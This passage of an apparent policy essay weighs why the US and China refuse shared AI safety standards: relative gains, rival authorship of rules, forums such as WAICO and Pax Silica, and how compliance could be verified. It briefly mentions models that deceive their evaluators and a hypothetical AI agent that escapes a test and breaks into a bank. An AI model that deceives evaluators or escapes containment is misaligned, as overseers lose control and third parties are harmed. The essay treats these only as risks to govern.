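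The American argument also tends to assume that Chinese companies are free of regulation. Abiri notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a draft plan for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and filings of companies' algorithms with the government. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency could give its companies a short-term advantage. So China does seem to have softened its rules with competition partly in mind, while still requiring reviews that the US federal government leaves voluntary. (Abiri cautions that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are closed.)

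Companies have a financial reason to repeat the claim. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued against a patchwork of state AI rules. The warning may be sincere, but OpenAI would save money if the government acted on it.

The United States and China both declined to sign the A Coruña text, which is hard to explain if states refuse standards because they favour a rival. A standard cannot favour each of two rivals over the other, so if the text had helped the United States relative to China, the United States should have been keener to sign. The theory could still hold if the governments were uncertain about which of them the text would favour. Abiri suggests that racing makes each power wary of limits that might restrain it more than its rival, and both can have this fear at once, though at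 least one of them must be wrong. But it is at least as likely that both governments simply disliked limits on their armed forces.

### Whose tests become the norm

A standard based on tests that American laboratories already use would cost them almost nothing to meet, whereas Chinese companies would have to adapt. If buyers in other countries then treated passing the tests as a mark of quality, Chinese companies would also lose sales.

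The US and Chinese governments both want other countries to build on their technology. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US chip controls, says the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Nvidia has favoured some chip sales to China partly to keep developers there within an American ecosystem. China offers its own inducements, and Ng and Chan report that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years.

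None of these statements mentions safety tests, so it is only an inference that commercial interests lead either government to refuse a testing standard. The inference is plausible, because a country that wants foreign customers to use its models has reason to want them to trust its own tests rather than another country's.

### Doubts that a lead would last

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty development removes.

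Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computing methods, the open release of models and researchers moving between companies and countries.

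His argument is about deregulation at home, but it is also relevant to refusing agreements with a rival. If leads last only months, a standard that delayed the United States by a few months would do little lasting harm, and both governments would have less reason to worry about relative gains. In the worked example, *k* would be lower.

However, the figures end in February 2025 and do not show how large the gap is now. Scores on tests like MMLU also bunch together once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so the gap on harder tasks may have been larger. Nor does past convergence refute the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect the pattern to change once AI systems can do AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of race rhetoric, finds it plausible that a lead could become permanent beyond some point.

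Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty. If so, a shared standard would place less of a burden on either side, and an unequal split of that burden would matter less. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a company that must delay a frontier model for safety tests may be in a different position from a carmaker that must reduce emissions.

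### Accidents that would harm both countries

The worked example leaves out the harm that a safety standard is supposed to prevent. Suppose each country also faces an expected loss of *d* from accidents if there is no standard, and either standard removes that loss. Having no standard is then worth (1 − *d*)(1 − *k*) to China, and China joins the US text if *k* < (1 + *d*)/(3 + *d*).

The limit is still 1/3 when *d* = 0, but it rises to 1/2 when *d* = 1 and to 3/4 when *d* = 5. The more both countries have to lose, the more willing China is to accept a standard that favours the United States. The limit never reaches 1, because a government that cared only about the gap would not mind a disaster that hurt both countries equally. No government is likely to take that view of a catastrophe on its own territory.

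The most extreme shared accident is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Amadori and colleagues say that people who fear this largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will advance, but disagree with it about whether anyone could control the result. If nobody could, being first would bring no advantage, and a common standard that prevented the loss of control would be worth a great deal even to the side that benefited less.

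To cooperate, both governments would have to see the danger as shared, but many of their public statements describe the rival as the danger. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could be used to "weaponize" weaknesses in computer networks and threaten Chinese infrastructure. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Such fears give each side a reason to want a larger lead. An accident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve a hostile government, would be a better basis for cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke that September of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, though he no longer speaks for the government.

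### Doubts that there is a single race

Several scholars, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, question the idea of an AI arms race. One reason for doubt is that China and the United States may be pursuing different things. Abiri cites Chinese state media's account of Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, which emphasised self-reliance and practical applications in its headline. American leaders talk more about having the most capable models.

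If the two countries' goals do differ, their payoffs need not be as opposed as a race implies. A standard could require strict tests for the most capable models and leave ordinary open ones alone, and each government might then keep most of what it values. But the difference is not clear-cut. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said would be the largest open-source model in the world, and Bessent has called for more open American models to counter China's. The standard's drafters would therefore have to decide how to treat models that are both frontier and open, and American and Chinese companies would again have different interests on that question.

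## Refusal because the rival wrote the rules

A government may reject a standard even if it would burden both rivals equally, because of who wrote it or who would run it. There are at least three versions of this complaint, with different remedies:

- The state had no part in the drafting. Reopening the text, or having both rivals sponsor it, might satisfy it.
- The forum excludes the state. Admission might satisfy it, or a right to accept the text without joining.
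- The state denies that any outside body has authority over it. It would accept only a text without legal force, or one that each country enacts for itself.

China mostly complains about drafting and exclusion. The Trump administration mostly objects to outside authority.

In the worked example, a neutral standard gave each country 3, compared with 1 without one. Suppose the United States wrote that neutral standard, and China valued joining it by *a* less because the text was American. China would then join if 3 − 3*k* − *a* > 1 − *k*, which simplifies to *a* < 2(1 − *k*). If China did not mind American gains (*k* = 0), it would sign as long as *a* was below 2. At *k* = 1/2, the limit falls to 1. So a smaller objection to authorship is enough to make a government refuse if it already worries about its rival's gains.

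Such a grievance can be reasonable. The countries that write a text know where it favours them, and outsiders may find out only after signing. The writers also often run the secretariat and lead later revisions. But some of the resistance may be plain distrust. In a survey in the 1980s, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues described a nuclear disarmament proposal to American pedestrians. When told it came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, but only 44% did when told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Diplomats have more time and expertise than pedestrians, so the effect on them may be smaller.

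### China's case

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which its foreign ministry published in October 2023. The ministry argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others' progress. It also supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China still signed the Bletchley Declaration less than two weeks later.

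China's action plan of July 2025 kept the emphasis on wide participation. It describes AI as an "international public good", as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day China released the plan.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The Greek technology site Infocom reported that he compared AI development to a symphony of international cooperation and rejected a "solo" by one country.

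On 15 November 2026, the United States announced a new declaration with nine partners. Asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). Her wording closely follows the 2023 Initiative.

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that poorer countries risk remaining data suppliers, customers and "rule adopters" while a few countries and companies control computing power and set standards. Yao therefore wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and warns against "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries".

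These documents make it hard to claim that China opposes international AI rules in general. But MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compiled its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, and it did not set out to collect evidence to the contrary. China also risks little by calling for consensus, since consensus would let it block a rule it disliked.

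China has a real complaint about exclusion. It cannot join the OECD without the consent of every member, and the G7 is a closed group. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of government AI testing bodies, but China was not. Sam Daws, an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that there should be scope for China to attend the network's meetings.

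### The American case

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control over AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen in November 2026, warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

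America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, names the UN, the OECD and the G7 among bodies that have proposed AI frameworks, and says too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also says Chinese companies have tried to use some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The United States belongs to both the OECD and the G7, but China is not a member of either, so the administration's distrust of international bodies extends beyond those in which China has a vote.

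The best argument for the American position is probably accountability. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not a UN committee that does so. The United States has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, despite its dominance in AI computing power, so a majority could favour rules whose costs fell mainly on American companies.

However, General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states, so this is an argument against a regulator that does not exist. The United States is also in an awkward position when it rejects outside control over AI but applies its own chip rules to data centres in other countries. An American official could reply that a government may set conditions on what its own companies export. But a Chinese company that loses access to a data centre in Malaysia because of those rules still had no part in writing them.

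Rejecting a forum also lets others set its agenda. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' portion of the 2025 APEC summit, where Xi promoted WAICO.

### Changing forums and creating new ones

States unhappy with an international body can try to change it from within, take the issue elsewhere or found a rival. Forum shopping means choosing the venue whose members and voting rules suit a state best. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how dissatisfied states use one institution to challenge the rules or practices of another. They call moving an issue to another existing body "regime shifting" and setting up a new body "competitive regime creation".

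In one of their examples, Germany and other supporters of renewable power helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency, which is linked to the OECD, paid too little attention to renewables. Threatening to found a rival body can also be useful, because the existing one may reform to keep its members.

China's attempt to move military AI to the UN is a fairly clear case of regime shifting. WAICO looks more like competitive regime creation, although its founders present it as supporting the UN. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, is harder to classify because AI supply chains had no established body for it to challenge.

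| Body | Members | Aims | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026, including China | AI cooperation, access for poorer countries, compatible technical standards | An international organisation under a treaty, still setting up |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the United States | Secure supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals | Non-binding declarations and some American funding |
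| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion of AI's benefits, risks and human oversight | Meetings, with one more session due in 2027 |

### WAICO

WAICO's first 29 members signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

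*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Harmonised standards could include safety tests, but the list does not mention inspecting laboratories or blocking the release of a dangerous model. So WAICO looks much more like a development and standards body than a safety regulator.

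Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all the original signatories. The site mainly covers cars and gadgets, but its list includes every signatory that RCC names. Twelve of the countries are Asian, 10 are African, four are Latin American and three are European (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). None of the 29 belongs to the OECD, but three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, are OECD Key Partners, as is China.

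Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, China's foreign ministry said in a Xinhua report that day. Many governments held back, at least at first, although official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

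Signing a treaty of this kind normally shows that a government intends to join, and ratification completes its consent. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily. The foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running. The ministry described the planned work as practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

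### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a declaration by the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said Pax Silica aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to pressure a country, and was not meant to isolate anyone. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. American grants of $1 million to $50 million are to fund projects such as a system for tracking the origin of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

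On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, signed by the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. They also call for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase American officials usually apply to China.

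All ten signatories take part in Pax Silica, but they are fewer than half of the 24 parties that had joined by June. The EU and Kazakhstan, which both joined Pax Silica that month, have not signed. Signing also does not guarantee unrestricted access to American chips, since the new export rule still requires licences for Singapore.

China has grounds for calling this an exclusive grouping. But the declaration is mostly about securing supply chains, and the parts VOA reports don't require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, so it is weak evidence that the United States is shutting China out of AI safety rules.

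### The UN Global Dialogue

China's objection about exclusion does not apply to the UN Global Dialogue, because every UN member can take part. The General Assembly set its terms in Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human oversight. Some participants at a later expert meeting organised by Tanner and colleagues saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

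The dialogue has little authority, so the United States has little reason to fear it. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, while its scientific panel has a three-year term. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. So the administration was willing to talk at the UN, although it apparently voted against the panel's membership.

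### Do the objections hold up?

If China objects mainly because others write the rules, it should be readier to accept rules from bodies where it has a vote. The evidence is mixed. China takes part in technical standards work, and Daws calls international standard-setting one of the most productive areas of cooperation despite the rivalry. At a UN-backed summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. But China did not support the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, even though it had a vote and the resolution was not binding.

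Helping to write rules does not guarantee that a state will accept rulings made under them. China took part in negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and ratified it in 1996, but rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against it under the convention.

WAICO is not yet much of a test, because its known functions would demand little of China. A requirement that Chinese companies delay a model for safety tests would be a far better one. WAICO is also in tension with China's other commitments. Yao reports that the BRICS countries, which include China, rejected fragmented and duplicated AI governance and wanted the UN at the centre. A new organisation in Shanghai, proposed and hosted by China, could easily add to the duplication. Its supporters would reply that it works with the UN, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative,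 according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The United States has also turned away from rules it helped to write. It was one of the main architects of the World Trade Organization's dispute system, then blocked appointments to its appeals body until that body stopped working in 2019.

The American objection is nevertheless the more consistent of the two. The administration says it rejects outside authority, and the international AI texts it has led or signed since 2025 have been non-binding. The administration was also willing to deal with China directly. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. This suggests that China's involvement alone does not make the United States refuse a safety measure, and that the United States may prefer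 a bilateral arrangement to one run by an international body.

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each apparently let the other's pass without a vote. So neither seems to reject a mild text just because the other wrote it, though there is no comparable evidence for a strict one.

### Countries in both camps or neither

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but signed the San Francisco Declaration. Kenya helped found the network of testing bodies and also signed the WAICO agreement.

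These countries have good reason to avoid choosing. Malaysia, another WAICO signatory, has AI infrastructure that runs on Chinese chips and open Chinese models, according to Yao, but its data centres also depend on American export licences. Yao argues that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards give small and medium-sized countries less room to set their own policies. He is referring mainly to American policy, but a separate set of WAICO standards would restrict these countries in the same way.

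More than 100 of the UN's 193 members are neither among WAICO's 38 founding members nor among Pax Silica's June signatories, even if the EU's signature is counted as covering every EU country. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Countries outside both groups might find an agreement written jointly by the United States and China no more acceptable than one written by either alone.

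### Would a universal forum produce weaker rules?

The usual objection to including every government is that each additional one can water down the text. If every government must agree, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting a particular safety requirement, the requirement has about a 68% chance of being accepted in a body of 38 members, the size of both the OECD and WAICO. With 193 members, the chance falls to about 14%.

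Governments do not decide independently, since allies often object to the same things. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but a majority cannot make the United States or China comply, and those two countries have most of the relevant computing power. For a standard on frontier models, a detailed text that both accept would probably be a better starting point than a vague one that everybody accepts.

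That approach has a precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither had to accept a text written by its rival alone. Other countries then won changes, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. China, which had no part in the drafting, denounced the treaty as an instrument of superpower monopoly, even though it recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state. China did not join until 1992.

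## Refusal because compliance cannot be checked

Even if the United States and China wrote a standard together, each would have to believe that the other was following it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the United States could not know whether China was complying. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, saying "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press. On this view, a pledge restricts only the side that honors it, so signing one is worse than having no agreement.

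The argument rests on three assumptions: that China would cheat if it could, that the United States would not notice, and that the United States would keep its own pledge anyway. On the first, Sacks says that China has "already rejected" slowing down and, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that it "will race ahead" if American companies pause. But it is not clear that China has rejected a mutual pledge. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads the Chinese foreign ministry's September statement as a response to how Americans framed the calls for a slowdown, rather than as a position on any specific mechanism. A Chinese official could also make the same argument about American laboratories.

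The second assumption matters most, as a simple model shows. Suppose a country gains *g* by breaking a pledge and loses *L* if the other side catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The pledge deters cheating only if *pL* > *g*, or equivalently *p* > *g*/*L*. If the loss is four times the gain, a detection rate just above 25% is enough. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter cheating. Sacks is in effect claiming that *p* is close to zero.

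### Two theories of compliance

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments rarely decide to break a treaty by weighing costs and benefits. States mostly sign treaties that suit them, and officials then follow the rules because reopening every decision takes time and anyone who proposes an open breach has to justify it. Breaches usually result from unclear wording, a government's inability to carry out its promise, or the time an economy or society takes to change.

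The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty required governments to stop certain nuclear tests of their own, which any government can do. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide is much harder to carry out, because a government has to change what power stations and drivers do. An AI testing standard would be more like the sulphur dioxide treaty, since companies train most of the leading models. A government could sign in good faith and still fail to make its companies comply.

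(Chayes and Chayes admit that their starting point is an assumption. They think nobody can show statistically that states generally keep treaties, or that states keep them only when it suits them.)

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a high rate of compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By that measure SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was shallow, because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

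In their model, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a deeper accord raises *g*, so *p* or *L* has to rise as well.

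Downs and colleagues also point to deliberate cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. So detecting a breach doesn't help much if the government that detects it is unwilling to act.

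The hardest cases for this theory are the agreements that cut American and Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War, which were fairly deep but had no strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but doubt that these were as deep as they look, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its weapons anyway. Their explanation is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

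An accord might require both countries to hold back any frontier model that fails an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. Chayes and Chayes would expect most disputes to be about what counts as "frontier" or "dangerous", and about companies that regulators cannot fully supervise. They would recommend consultation, technical help and annexes that the parties can update by vote. Downs and colleagues would expect both governments to be tempted to cheat, and therefore either to refuse the accord or to insist on penalties.

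Both theories allow for a vague first agreement, so we cannot tell from the summit declarations which is right. They differ on how a vague text becomes a strict one. Trade gives some support to Downs and colleagues, because when governments agreed to deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also took away the losing party's power to veto rulings. Their theory seems the better guide to limits on frontier models, where successful cheating could bring large gains. I expect confusion and weak capacity to cause more of the breaches of milder duties, such as publishing a safety policy.

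### What could be checked, and by whom

| Commitment | Who could check | Observable sign | Likely error | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Anyone | The published text | The company does not follow it | Almost none |
| Report incidents | The rival government, victims, security firms | A notice after an incident | Silence passes for safety | Weaknesses in models and networks |
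| Evaluate models | Joint testers or an agreed third party | Results that others can reproduce | The developer submits a different model | Model weights, test questions on weapons |
| Limit large training runs | Inspectors, or devices in data centres | Chip logs, network traffic, power use | A developer disguises a run or splits it between sites | Code, training data, research plans |
| Declare chips and data centres | Inspectors, chip makers, intelligence agencies | Chips in racks, sales records, satellite images | Smuggled chips or hidden sites | Locations, hardware, site security |

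The commitments that are easiest to check reveal the least about safety. Anyone can confirm that a company has published a policy, but not that its engineers follow it. Unverified company reports have the same weakness. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 recommends that developers validate safety during training, but Zhao notes that the framework is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no right to continuing access.

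Evaluations provide more information, but testers have to know they have the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. Testers could then examine a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that training produces) and confirm that the same weights were in use after release. But current chips may not withstand a determined government's hackers. The tests may also miss dangers. The Chinese framework lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, and a secure chip would not prevent that.

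To check limits on training, a verifier could use compute accounting. The data centre lists every job its chips have run, and the verifier reruns a sample on computers both sides trust. They then check whether enough chip time is missing to hide a forbidden run. Suppose a hypothetical site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, giving 21.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run needs 5 million. The verifier must account for at least 77% of the chip time to rule out such a run. If a developer can spread the run over ten such sites, the figure rises to about 98%. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, in which many smaller data centres work together on one model.

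They consider one cruder method especially promising. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it could not efficiently exchange with other groups the much larger updates needed to train a big model. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code.

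Chips are easier to count than to monitor. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from elsewhere.

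In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and uses random audits to track who owns it. A registry that covered only American designs would miss the chips China makes for itself, so Chinese manufacturers would have to take part.

### How ready the methods are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed assessment, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification:

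- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think each verification layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and punished informers. States could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The working paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it had not been peer reviewed.

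Scher and Thiergart likewise say that physical inspections could start immediately, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that basic work on comparable devices, including finding or designing suitable hardware, was still unfinished.

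Governments could make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites. If the checks could not provide enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Sensitive sites might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This would solve much of the technical problem, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting these terms.

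Sacks is therefore roughly right about strict limits on training, at least for now. He is too pessimistic about counting declared chips, which mostly requires permission to enter buildings. US intelligence agencies can also look for violations without China's consent. They might not find enough to prove a breach in public, but the inequality above requires only a high enough chance of detection, and a would-be cheat cannot be sure what the agencies know.

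### Comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It required any new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Many Soviet arms-control violations were alleged, but Chayes and Chayes regard only this one as beyond reasonable dispute.

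The Krasnoyarsk radar was an enormous building that took years to construct, and American satellites photographed it before it was finished. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a laboratory can copy onto storage devices, so deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. If the developer releases the weights publicly, as many Chinese companies do, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

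This is why most proposals for verification concentrate on chips. Belfield says many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so chips may be easier to track than nuclear equipment. But he also says the case for such controls would weaken if distributed training improved or better algorithms reduced the computing power developers need. Distributed training could let developers combine many small computing sites, whereas nobody could have built a useful missile-defence radar by combining hundreds of small ones in ordinary office buildings.

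Satellites did not prevent every dispute either. The United States put opaque covers over missile silos while it worked on them, although it had promised in another 1972 agreement not to obstruct verification by deliberate concealment. In the 1980s it checked its own missile-defence tests against classified rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same assurance from Moscow. An American laboratory that used confidential tests to declare its model safe would be asking China for similar trust.

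### Safety research that rivals could share

A verification method is more useful if both sides help develop it, because then neither has to trust a device the other designed alone. But each side may worry that working together on safety would also help its rival build better AI.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in four areas of research would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. It rates verification methods and shared protocols as the most suitable areas, and infrastructure and evaluations as more difficult.

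Verification research is well suited to cooperation between rival countries because it mostly confirms claims already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does little to improve the resulting model. The main dangers are that inspectors learn about a data centre's security or that one side hides a flaw in the method so it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Negotiators could limit what inspectors learn by copying the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

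Protocols are written procedures, such as how to report an incident or what a company's safety framework should contain. They usually record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. But governments and companies can push for wording that favours their own industry.

Joint evaluations carry more risk because the methods that get a model to show its most dangerous abilities can also teach a rival how to improve models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing but also improves its performance. Tests for cyberattack skills could also reveal national secrets. A rival could use shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, to train ordinary models or harmful ones. Some work in both areas looks safer, including tests for false or biased answers and common software for running evaluations.

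These are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. A topic can be safe to share because it is not very important. Verification is important, however, because progress on it would directly weaken Sacks's objection.

### Standards that each side gains by keeping

Some standards may need little verification. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing them was worthwhile even without inspections, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent an accidental launch. Even Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* (2026) that the United States and China might agree on cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" to use AI models for dangerous purposes.

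Zhao considers incident notification one of the most practical starting points for the American and Chinese governments, which have discussed a channel for it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. If Beijing traces the break-in to the United States without having been warned, it may conclude that the attack was deliberate. A quick warning would reduce that risk and help the bank stop the agent.

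In the earlier inequality, breaking the pledge now means staying silent. Let *g* be what a government gains by keeping its secrets and avoiding embarrassment, and *L* its loss if the rival finds out and suspects an attack. If *g* is 2 and *L* is 10, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. That chance might well be 50% for the break-in at the bank, because the victim has good reason to investigate. For a model that escapes its test environment but never leaves the company's network, it might be 2%, so the government would keep quiet.

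So the reply works fairly well for incidents that reach the other country, but badly for near misses at home, which may be the earliest warning that a type of model is dangerous. Even a notice about a cross-border incident may need some checking, because a government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The recipient would want technical evidence, such as records of what the agent did, which the sender might not want to hand over.

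A government that wanted to report everything might also fail because it lacked the capacity. It can only pass on what its companies tell it, and companies have their own reasons to hide failures. Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident and on who should receive what information about it. Each country would then need a domestic rule requiring companies to report in time for the warning to be useful, and protection for employees who report what their employer has not.

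## The OECD AI Principles and how they spread beyond its members

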